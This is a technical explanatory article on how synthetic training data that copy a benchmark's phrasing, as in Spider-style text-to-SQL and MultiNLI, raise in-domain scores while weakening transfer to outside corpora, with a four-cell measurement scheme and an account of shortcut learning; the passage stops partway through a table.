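# Synthetic training data that copies a corpus's surface patterns: higher scores in domain, weaker transfer

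## What the effect is and how it is measured

Synthetic data are training examples whose input, label or both come from a program or a model instead of from real use. Developers rely on them because human annotation is slow and expensive. The program or model that makes them, called the generator, often works from an existing dataset, and its output can copy that dataset's phrasing. A model trained on this output may then score higher on the dataset but improve less, or get worse, on text by people who write differently. This effect is convenient to study in text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query, because researchers have many datasets for it and the phrasing varies widely among them.

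SQL is the standard language for database queries. A query names a table, the columns to return and the conditions that a row must meet. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the most widely used text-to-SQL datasets, in which 11 college students produced 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. One Spider question asks for "the emails of the professionals who live in the state of Hawaii" or Wisconsin. The database has a table called professionals with columns called email address and state, so the question already contains nearly every word that the query needs. GeoQuery, an older collection of geography questions, includes "How many people live in mississippi?" The correct query returns the population column of the state table, but neither "population" nor "state" appears in the question. The phrase "how many" is also misleading, because it usually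 calls for SQL's counting operator but does not here.

Both examples come from *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (Suhr, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which also measured how common the difference is. It estimated how often a question names every column that its query compares with something the user mentioned (state with Hawaii, for example). The figure was 72.4% for Spider's development questions, 32.4% for GeoQuery, and between 0 and 8.2% for seven other older datasets. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) recounted after leaving out questions whose queries make no such comparison, and got 39.2% for Spider and 3.9% for GeoQuery. The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule, but Spider's is much higher than GeoQuery's under both.

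These datasets differ in more than phrasing. In Scholar, a set of questions about academic papers, the annotators answer a request for papers with their ID numbers, although the same table has a column of titles. Nobody could guess that from the question. Suhr and colleagues traced 40% of their parser's errors on the older datasets to matching a name with the wrong column, and 26.9% to arbitrary conventions like this one about which column to return (one prediction can contain several errors). So a low score on another dataset doesn't by itself show that a parser has trouble with unfamiliar language.

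### Training data, test data and shortcuts

Machine learning benchmarks split their data into a training set and a test set. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers can do anything with the training set, and the test set is used to rank the models. The test set is "held out", meaning the model never trains on it, so a model cannot score well just by memorizing the training examples. Yu and colleagues made their split stricter than most by putting different databases in the two parts. But the same small group of students produced the whole dataset, so a habit such as naming the columns appears in both parts. The in-domain score is performance on held-out items of this kind.

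*RingSQL* (Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of questions and SQL queries from 32 hand-written templates and template-making programs. One template is for questions about whether one thing happened before another. The generator fills its slots from a database, for instance with two song titles and the release-date column, then converts the filled template into SQL and into a correct but stiff question. A language model then rewrites the question. Its prompt contains three similar question-query pairs from Spider and an instruction to make the new question "more similar to the examples provided".

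The imitated corpus is the real dataset whose patterns the synthetic data copy, in this case Spider. An outside corpus, such as GeoQuery, is a real dataset for the same task, written by people with different linguistic habits. Transfer means a model's performance on an outside corpus without further training on it.

A surface pattern is a regularity in word choice, word order, length or layout that is detectable without understanding the text. One example is the use of column names in text-to-SQL questions, which Suhr and colleagues found by string matching. A surface pattern becomes a shortcut when a model uses it in place of the property that defines the task, which can happen because the two coincide in the training data. In text-to-SQL, the model should work out which column the user means, but it can instead look for a column whose name appears in the question. Deng and colleagues give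 an example in which the question doesn't contain the column's name. When asked for the names of tournaments with more than 10 matches, a parser trained on Spider returned the first names of players. The correct column was tourney_name, which does not match the string "tournaments".

A held-out test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved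 the shapes to other corners, because it had learned location instead of shape.

### The four-cell comparison

To find out what synthetic data did, one needs two models and two test sets. The first model trains on real data only. The second trains on the same real data plus the synthetic data. Each takes a test on the imitated corpus and a test on an outside corpus, which gives four scores:

| | Imitated corpus | Outside corpus |
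|---|---|---|
| Real data only | R_in | R_out |
| Real plus synthetic data | S_in | S_out |

The in-domain gain is G_in = S_in − R_in, and the outside gain is G_out = S_out − R_out. The gap between the corpora is R_in − R_out for the first model and S_in − S_out for the second, so it grows by G_in − G_out.

Reports that leave out some of the cells can mislead readers. The left column alone gives no information about transfer. If only the bottom row is reported, readers see a model that does well on one corpus and badly on another, and they may blame the generator. But such a gap can appear without any synthetic data. When Suhr and colleagues trained a parser on Spider alone, it correctly answered 68.4% of Spider questions and 35.6% of GeoQuery questions, a gap of almost 33 points.

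The choice of outside corpus matters too. GeoQuery differs from Spider in its databases and conventions as well as its language. To avoid this problem, Deng and colleagues made Spider-Realistic from 508 of the harder questions in Spider's development set. They removed or paraphrased most mentions of column names and left the correct queries unchanged. Spider-Realistic is a rewritten part of Spider, not an independent corpus, and a single researcher did the rewriting. But it holds nearly everything except the phrasing fixed, which no natural pair of corpora does.

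Their results fill the four cells for GRAPPA, a language encoder that its developers had pretrained partly on 475,000 synthetic examples. Their templates came from existing text-to-SQL datasets and put column names directly into the questions, where Spider's questions also tend to have them. The baseline was BERT, a standard encoder without that pretraining, in the same parser. The measure was exact match, which compares the parts of the predicted query with those of the correct one.

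| | Spider | Spider-Realistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.8 | 58.1 | 11.7 |
| GRAPPA | 73.4 | 59.3 | 14.1 |
| Gain | +3.6 | +1.2 | |

The gain shrank by two thirds when the questions no longer named the columns. This fits the shortcut account, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic data. GRAPPA had also trained on about 391,500 examples from existing text-and-table datasets, and the version tested had seen extra questions from GeoQuery and a film database. Questions from those two sources seldom name columns, so if anything they should have helped on Spider-Realistic. A difference of 1.2 points on 508 questions is also only about six questions, which is too small to rely on without repeated training runs.

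### Three outcomes that reports confuse

"The synthetic data did not generalise" can describe at least three different results. The mildest is a widening gap, where G_in is larger than G_out, though both may be positive. GRAPPA is an example. It would still have slightly helped someone whose users write questions like those in Spider-Realistic.

In other cases the gain does not carry over, so G_in is positive while G_out is about zero. *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL* (2023) reports a similar result. The experimenters added one synthetic example for every five real Spider examples. Accuracy rose on a synthetic test set that shared the new pairings of wording and database structure, but not on Spider's original development set. Their explanation is that the added examples did not supply the pairings that are rare in Spider's training set but appear in its development set.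 Because the test that improved was itself synthetic, the experiment resembles the four-cell comparison but is not an instance of it. The explanation that extra data help where their patterns recur still applies directly to that comparison.

The outside score can also fall in absolute terms, which makes G_out negative. In two small experiments, Sterbentz and colleagues added 1,000 of their synthetic examples to 5,000 human-written ones. The human-written examples came from Spider in one experiment and from BIRD, another human-annotated text-to-SQL dataset, in the other. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model each time and measured execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the right result.

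| Real training data | Spider, before and after | Spider-Realistic, before and after | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 77.27 → 80.08 | 69.09 → 75.79 | 8.18 → 4.29 |
| BIRD | 79.30 → 79.59 | 73.82 → 70.67 | 5.48 → 8.92 |

With BIRD as the real data, adding synthetic examples barely changed the scores on Spider and on BIRD itself (51.62 to 51.56), but lowered the Spider-Realistic score by 3.15 points, or 16 of 508 questions. With Spider as the real data, adding examples from the same synthetic pool raised the score more on the reworded questions in Spider-Realistic than on the original Spider questions, halving the gap between them. The generator alone therefore does not determine whether such data harm transfer, which probably depends on what the real data already contain. Sterbentz and colleagues suggest a mismatch of distributions in the BIRD case but leave the cause open.

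These outcomes are easy to confuse because, when the in-domain score rises, the gap widens both if the gain fails to carry over and if the score outside falls. A report that gives only the wider gap doesn't show whether results for people outside the imitated corpus improved, stayed the same or got worse, which is the main thing to know when deciding whether to use the data. A wider gap is a reason to look for better data if those results improved, but if they got worse, that may be a reason to leave the synthetic data out.

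A result on one out-of-domain test does not always hold on others. *SemanticAgent* (2026) compares a new synthetic text-to-SQL dataset with an earlier one, OmniSQL, on three base models. On Spider-DK, a variant of Spider that requires more domain knowledge, the models trained on the new data scored 1.3, 3.3 and 1.7 points higher, but they had no consistent advantage on Spider-Realistic.

### What "inflated" means

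A score is inflated when it rises by more than the ability people take it to measure. An inflated score can still be accurate, since a model that scores 80% on Spider does answer 80% of Spider's test questions correctly. But it may be wrong to infer from the score that the model is better at answering questions about databases, and how wrong depends on how broad the claim is.

In another *RingSQL* experiment, Sterbentz and colleagues generated their questions a second time without Spider examples in the rewriting prompt. The model trained on the version with examples scored 2.2 points higher on Spider's development set but 1.0 point lower on Spider-Realistic. They describe the examples as "stylistic anchors" that bring the questions closer to the benchmarks' phrasing, and they recommend replacing them with examples of how the intended users ask questions. Treating the 2.2 points as a general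 improvement would be an overstatement, but it is hard to say by how much, because the prompt without examples also told the language model to avoid column names and to be brief. The version with examples also scored 1.7 points higher on BIRD, which suggests that part of its advantage was real.

### How it differs from leakage and model collapse

This effect can be mistaken for leakage, a better-known problem in which test items are in the training data, so the model can recall answers. The remedy for leakage is to delete the shared items or write new test items. Searches for shared items have become thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning but different wording. A training set can pass all of these checks and still copy a surface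 pattern, such as naming the column in every question, because the overlap is in how the questions are phrased across the whole set rather than in any single item.

New test items do not necessarily help either. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a new test set to resemble an existing public one as closely as possible, and found that scores on the public set were up to 16 points too high. This design suits detecting leakage but not reliance on a surface pattern, because a close copy of the old test repeats its phrasing and the shortcut still works.

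Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model with knowledge of what the evaluation will involve. They do not consider this malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) likewise argues that a model may score higher because it has had more exposure to the task, not because it is better. The remedy in this line of work is to give every model the same preparation before the test, which makes rankings fairer but does not show how any of the models would do on an outside corpus.

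Model collapse is a decline over repeated rounds in which each model trains on the previous model's output. Rare words and constructions disappear first, because each round draws mostly on what the previous model found probable. Keeping human-written text in the mix at every round counteracts this. Using a variety of source models may also help. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can preserve the breadth of a model's output. The effect of copied surface patterns, by contrast, can appear after a single round, even when the generator is only a set of templates. In the four-cell comparison, it appears even though the second model keeps all of the real data. Keeping human text is therefore no cure if that text comes from the imitated corpus, and using several source models will not help much if they all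 take their examples of style from the same place. The phrasing of the synthetic data has to change so that a model can no longer infer the answer from the pattern.

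## How generators copy a corpus's surface patterns

The surface patterns in synthetic data depend on how the generator makes its examples. The main kinds of generator are templates with slots, grammars, models fine-tuned on the imitated corpus, and prompted language models. Many pipelines combine them. RingSQL, for example, uses a language model to rewrite its template questions.

### Templates with slots

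A slot template is a sentence with gaps where the specific names and values would go. Yu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2018), in *SyntaxSQLNet*, made such templates from Spider to get more training examples of complex queries. A script removed the table names, column names and values from Spider's question-query pairs, then grouped the pairs whose queries had become identical. Without the simple queries, about 280 patterns remained, each with around 5 to 20 questions. They kept the 50 most frequent patterns and edited them by hand so that every slot in a question matched one slot in its query. For each table they used from WikiSQL, another text-to-SQL dataset, a second script picked ten patterns at random and filled the slots with that table's columns and values. This produced about 98,000 new pairs.

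The words around the slots come from Spider's student annotators, with light editing. The students often named the column in their questions, and the script makes this a fixed rule by writing the same column name into the question and the query. If the 50 patterns have 5 to 20 questions each, there are 250 to 1,000 question templates, and each appears roughly 100 to 400 times. The other 230 or so patterns don't appear.

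Adding these pairs raised exact match on Spider's test set from 19.7% to 27.2%. On the hardest test questions, the score fell from 4.9% to 4.6%, even though the extra data targeted complex queries. The experiment did not test on an outside corpus, so it measures only in-domain performance.

Slot templates are still used, now on a much larger scale. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes 4.3 million templates that yield about 1.08 billion instructions for training language models. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, although that limit would still allow nearly a million instructions from one template. About half of the instructions come from templates derived from GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, so a dataset can use many different templates and still draw heavily on the patterns of one corpus.

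### Grammars that pair meanings with sentences

With a grammar, the developer starts from the meanings the data should express and writes a stock phrase or sentence for each. A program then combines the phrases and fills in the vocabulary. In semantic parsing, the Overnight procedure uses a grammar to produce stiff sentences for crowdworkers to paraphrase. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) gives sentence patterns for nine of the grammatical contrasts in BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. One pattern, an auxiliary verb followed by a subject, "ever" and a verb phrase, yields questions like "Has Anna ever sung here?" The names and verbs change between examples, but "ever" is always in the same place.

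A grammar copies a corpus only as far as its developer writes similar sentences. Its particular weakness is that it may express each meaning in just one form. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built an extreme case from Wikipedia facts. They gave each relation, such as the country something belongs to, its own sequence of part-of-speech tags (labels such as noun, verb and adverb). For countries, one sentence links the two items with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The wording contains no hint of geography, so a model that learns to link this sentence form with countries is using syntax alone.

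### Models fine-tuned on the imitated corpus

Instead of writing templates, a developer can train a language model on the imitated corpus and have it write more examples. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) did this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MultiNLI, a standard dataset of about 392,000 sentence pairs. They put the label first in each training example so that they could later give the model a label and have it write a matching pair. The model produced 1.8 million pairs. They kept every output from which a program could extract both sentences, with no other filter.

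Fine-tuning a generator on a corpus makes the corpus's sentences more probable, so the generator can pick up any regularity in them without anyone choosing it or even noticing it. In MultiNLI, for example, when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the label is nearly always "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). Such pairs made up 1.64% of MultiNLI's entailment examples and 3.85% of the synthetic ones. Back-translation, a common source of synthetic data in machine translation, also uses a model trained on an existing corpus.

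### Language models prompted with examples or documents

A general-purpose language model can imitate a corpus without fine-tuning if the prompt contains a few examples from it. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) prints one such imitation beside its original. The original was an unpunctuated, lower-case social media comment proposing that fans celebrate a singer's time in his band on 25 March with "cute hashtags". The prompt asked for new comments with a similar meaning and the same intent. The model copied the content closely, keeping the singer, the date and the hashtags, but it replaced much of the style with its own, opening with "Hey guys" and writing a tidy, punctuated sentence. Developers can also specify a style in the prompt, such as a length or tone.

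Some pipelines choose their examples by frequency. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) generated synthetic chest X-ray reports to train a model to label medical findings. The pipeline ranked the medical terms in 2,425 real sentences by frequency, used frequent terms to retrieve the two or three most similar real reports, and had a language model write new one-sentence reports following their patterns. The synthetic reports were more alike than the real ones, even though the pipeline picked keywords at random from its pool to add variety. The average similarity of a report to its nearest neighbours in the same set was 0.914 for the synthetic reports and 0.850 for the real ones. Shetty and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent, plausible writing.

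In other pipelines the prompt contains a source document, and the questions the model writes about it determine which parts become training data. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) identified the passages that supported each generated question or request in three document collections. Between 75% and 94% of the text eventually supported at least one, but most of that coverage came early, and later questions kept returning to the same passages. Using five kinds of prompt, from factual questions to creative tasks, gave limited help because different kinds often selected the same text. The overlap between two kinds, measured as the text that both selected divided by the text that either selected, averaged 0.55 to 0.68 in one collection and about 0.39 to 0.46 in the other two.

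Layout was part of the reason. When the researchers put a banner reading "most important passage in this excerpt" above an inconspicuous paragraph, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. They also scattered copies of a web markup fragment, the kind left behind by poor cleaning, through the documents. With several combinations of model and prompt, more than half of the questions were about the fragment.

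### Why copying also narrows

Rare patterns can be lost at more than one stage. SyntaxSQLNet's developers deliberately kept the most common patterns, but random sampling also loses rare ones. If a pattern has probability p in each output, the chance that it is absent from n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A pattern that appears in one of every thousand outputs on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

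Setting a language model's temperature below 1 also favours whatever is already probable. Suppose a model chooses among three patterns with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. Real models apply temperature word by word, so the effect on whole patterns is less regular. *CircuitSynth* (2026) calls the tendency of prompted generators to oversample frequent patterns "coverage collapse".

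Raising the temperature does not necessarily make a model repeat fewer syntactic patterns. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs often in a corpus. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template but only one word. The researchers had a model summarise film reviews and counted the summaries that contained at least one common six-tag template. The share stayed between 96.6% and 97.4% as they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95.

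Many of these templates come from the generator's original training. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appear in the pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. Generators given the same prompt can still differ greatly in the patterns they produce. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares 10,000 outputs from each of several small models given the same mathematics prompt. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with the same ten characters (the label "Problem:") and used only 40 different openings in total, while SmolLM2 used 1,897. Models trained on SmolLM2's output scored higher on benchmarks despite its errors, though the two generators also differ in ways other than variety.

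A model can copy surface patterns from the synthetic data it is trained on. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026) describes adding question-answer pairs from a search system to a language model's training data. When a question asked someone's age, the synthetic answers systematically added dates. The answer for the film director Andrei Tarkovsky gave his age at death, 54, followed by his dates of birth and death. The trained model copied this format, answering that the poet Lermontov was 26 and adding "1814–1841".

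If the prompt first mentioned that Pushkin was born in 1799, the model also answered questions about dead writers' ages with only a birth year, such as 1814 for Lermontov, but it still gave the ages of living writers. When the example in the prompt contained no dates, it gave ages for both groups. After the team rewrote the synthetic pairs in varied styles and contexts and trained the model on them, the problem disappeared in the examples they tried. They report individual answers instead of an error rate, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

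### Measuring concentration

The following invented sample has ten real and ten synthetic questions about a database of singers and cities, sorted by syntactic template.

| Example of the template | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| What is the age of the singer? | 3 | 6 |
| How many singers live in Paris? | 2 | 3 |
| List the names of the singers. | 2 | 1 |
| Which singer is the oldest? | 1 | 0 |
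| Who sang in Rome? | 1 | 0 |
| Singers over 40, please. | 1 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the share of examples that use the most common templates, often the top ten. In a sample this small, the top two are enough. They cover 5 of the 10 real questions and 9 of the 10 synthetic ones. This measure ignores templates below the cut-off.

Entropy uses the whole distribution of templates. If template i has share pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when every example has the same template and rises as the examples spread over more templates. The real questions have an entropy of 2.45 bits and the synthetic ones 1.30 bits, equivalent to about 5.5 and 2.5 equally common templates (2 to the power H).

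Template entropy cannot exceed log₂ of the number of examples, so samples being compared should be the same size. The templates should also be coarse enough for examples to share them. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports the entropy of whole parse trees (diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure) for seven versions of synthetic datasets. All seven values are between 10.75 and 10.81, perhaps because few sentences have exactly the same tree.

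Unlike the previous two measures, the ratio of a template's frequency within a class to its overall frequency shows whether the template helps predict the answer. Shaib and colleagues (2025) call a template spuriously predictive of a domain when it is significantly more frequent there than in the whole dataset. Suppose that four questions in each invented sample require SQL's counting operator. In the synthetic sample, these include all three "how many" questions, so the template makes up 75% of the class and 30% of the sample, a ratio of 2.5. In the real sample, they include only one of the two "how many" questions, because the other asks for a city's population, which is already stored in a column. The template therefore makes up 25% of the class and 20% of the sample, a ratio of 1.25.

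A pattern can become more common without becoming more predictive. Zhang and Pavlick's counts show this for pairs in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first:

| | Share of entailment examples | Share of all examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 1.64% | 0.61% | 2.7 |
| Synthetic | 3.85% | 1.46% | 2.6 |

The generator more than doubled the pattern's frequency but left its link to the label almost unchanged.

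### How varied model-written text is within one domain

A fair comparison of human and model text has to keep the subject and type of writing roughly the same. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) did this in *Domain Regeneration* by giving models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article, or the title of a thread from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations, and having them write the rest. They compared the results with the human originals on readability and four measures of sentence structure. Llama's text varied less than the human text in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and domain, all except parse-tree depth on ELI5. In 9 of the 12 combinations where the human text had a long tail of unusually complex writing, the tail shrank. The averages rose in some cases and fell in others, so the models were not simply writing plainer prose. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer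 ones may do better.

Schaffelder and Gatt also found that, as the amount of text increased, vocabulary grew much faster in human writing than in synthetic writing, whichever model produced it.

The amount of narrowing depends on the generator's design as well as the model. In TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, 59.38% of the stories contain "once upon a time". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) presents an alternative whose most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.49% of stories.

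In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report synthetic notes that lost little variety in form but were much narrower in content. Their generator drew facts from distributions estimated on a private collection of social workers' notes, and its prompts included some of the real notes as examples of style. The researchers labelled each sentence with one of 12 documentation moves, such as recording a client's response or making a referral. The moves occurred in similar proportions in the real and synthetic notes, and the variety of patterns they formed did not collapse. A sentence repeated the previous sentence's move 20.9% of the time in the real notes and 13.6% in the synthetic ones, so by this measure the synthetic notes were less repetitive. But among clients with several notes, the synthetic cases came close to only 4.3% of the real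 case histories, while a random sample of the same number of real clients came close to 18.6% of the rest.

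## How a model comes to rely on a pattern

A copied pattern can distort a model's scores only if training leads the model to use it. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. For each training example, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is almost zero when p is near 1 and becomes very large as p approaches 0, which happens when the model is confident in a wrong label. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss.

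The loss depends only on the probability and the label, so it is the same whether a model reaches its answer for good reasons or bad ones. A text-to-SQL parser that matches column names has the same loss as one that works out what the user means if both choose the right column with the same confidence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a rule of thumb usually works, the loss puts little pressure on a model to learn anything harder.

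That incentive also weakens during training. With two labels, each example pushes the model's score towards the correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The push is 0.4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a shortcut lets the model answer most examples confidently, those examples hardly change it. Examples that the shortcut gets wrong still push hard, but if there are few of them, their combined effect is small.

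### Why easy patterns come first

In most datasets the meaning of the text predicts the label at least as well as any surface pattern, so the loss alone doesn't explain why a model relies on the pattern. How easily the model can extract each of them from its input also matters. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this first on a toy task with 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared. The true rule varied between runs, from an easy one (whether the number 1 appeared) to a hard one (whether the first and last numbers were the same).

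The researchers measured a rule's difficulty by its description length. They trained a classifier on growing portions of the data and added up its prediction losses on each next portion, so a feature that it learned quickly got a low total. The easy rule had a description length of 0.29 kilobits and the hard one 398. At first, the shortcut (the presence of a 2) and the true rule always held together. The researchers then replaced some of the examples with ones that contained a 2 but did not satisfy the true rule. With the easy rule, replacing 0.1% of the examples brought the error to zero. With the hard rule, the network still failed even when a large part of the training set contradicted the shortcut.

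Lovering and colleagues' second experiment used 20 sets of English sentences, generated from grammars, in which the model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one set, the true rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences were longer. For each set, they found the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the shortcut for the model to become almost perfect. This share was smaller when the true feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the true feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the training data never contradicted the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes the reliance. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning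 of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested the same account with a different training method and reached the conclusion in its title.

Which patterns a model can easily extract depends on its earlier training. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that pretraining can teach a language model to prefer linguistic features to surface ones, but only with a lot of data. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reported a similar benefit from scale. The same synthetic dataset may therefore lead a small model to rely on surface patterns but have little effect on a large one.

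Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complex ones, leads to a similar explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks used only the digit. When they shuffled the digits between pictures, the networks' performance fell to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. On simpler artificial data, networks relied on the easiest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the harder features allowed 100%.

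*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found a more gradual trade-off between how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the model, by varying the two separately. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square each partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger, an image classifier relied on its colour more than an ideal classifier would, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and further layers made it stronger.

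A model doesn't always rely most on the feature it learns first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) mentions image networks that end up favouring shape although they learn colour earlier. It also reports that simple features take up more of a network's internal representations than complex ones, even after the network has learned to compute both equally well.

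In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved how one such case develops in a two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, and a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. Once the network classifies the examples that fit the shortcut by a large margin, learning slows and the true rule stays suppressed. If exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. They have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true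 rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

### What synthetic examples add

Exceptions to a pattern limit how much a model relies on it, and synthetic data can dilute those exceptions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 real examples carry a pattern that points to the correct label 80% of the time. If a generator adds 4,000 examples that all carry the pattern and have the label it points to, the pattern now matches the label in about 97% of the examples that carry it.

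| | Real only | Real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Carry the pattern | 600 | 4,600 |
| Pattern agrees with the label | 480 | 4,480 |
| Pattern disagrees with the label | 120 | 120 |
| Agreement among those that carry it | 80% | 97.4% |
| Exceptions as a share of all examples | 12% | 2.4% |

If the pattern were the model's only evidence, the loss would be lowest when the model's confidence equalled the agreement rate, which is odds of 4 to 1 before mixing and about 37 to 1 afterwards. A simple classifier adds up its evidence as logarithms of odds, so the best weight for the pattern rises from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 37.3 = 3.62. To outweigh the pattern, evidence from the meaning must then favour the other label by more than about 37 to 1, up from 4 to 1, although the real examples have not changed.

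Now suppose that reading the meaning gives the right answer on 75% of pattern-bearing items in both corpora. Following the pattern scores 80% on such items in the imitated corpus. In an outside corpus where the pattern and the label are unrelated, and the two labels are equally common, it scores 50%. Let w be the share of these items on which the model follows the pattern. Its expected scores are then:

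- imitated corpus: 80w + 75(1 − w) = 75 + 5w
- outside corpus: 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w

A model that switches completely, from w = 0 to w = 1, gains 5 points in domain and loses 25 out of domain. The gap between its in-domain and out-of-domain scores grows from 0 to 30 points. A partial switch changes both scores less, but the loss is still five times the gain.

Test sets also contain items without the pattern. Suppose the synthetic data don't change scores on those items. If 60% of in-domain test items carry the pattern, a 5-point gain on them raises the overall score by only 3 points. Outside the domain, a 25-point loss on items with the pattern lowers the overall score by 15 points if the pattern is equally common there, and by 5 points if 20% of items carry it. A developer who looks only at the in-domain score sees a modest, believable improvement.

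The in-domain gain exists only because the pattern is right 80% of the time in the real corpus, while the model scores 75% from the meaning. A model that scores 85% from the meaning would lose 5 points in domain too if it followed the pattern. Training on the mixture could still teach it to do so, because the pattern is right 97.4% of the time there. A copied pattern therefore inflates the in-domain score only when following it in the real corpus is more accurate than relying on the model's own grasp of the task, which is more likely for a weak model.

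More data can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but only if the data show where the shortcut fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where it predicts badly. A simple rule gives the shortest total on a small dataset, but as the dataset grows, a complex rule can save enough on corrections to make up for its own extra length. They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the true feature. Across all their configurations, the dataset sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

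The same calculation applies to the invented example. With the pattern alone, describing the labels takes 0.722 bits per example at 80% agreement, or 433 bits for the 600 real examples. Adding 4,000 real examples with the same agreement would raise the total to 3,321 bits, enough to justify a much more complex rule. Adding the 4,000 synthetic examples instead raises it only to 802 bits. The dataset is the same size either way, but with the synthetic examples, learning more than the pattern can save far fewer bits.

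### Word overlap in natural language inference

The best-studied shortcut of this kind is word overlap in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. McCoy and colleagues proposed three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MultiNLI and counted the training pairs that support and contradict each one.

| Rule of thumb | A wrong inference it accepts | Support | Contradict | Agreement |
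|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any sentence made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause from the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

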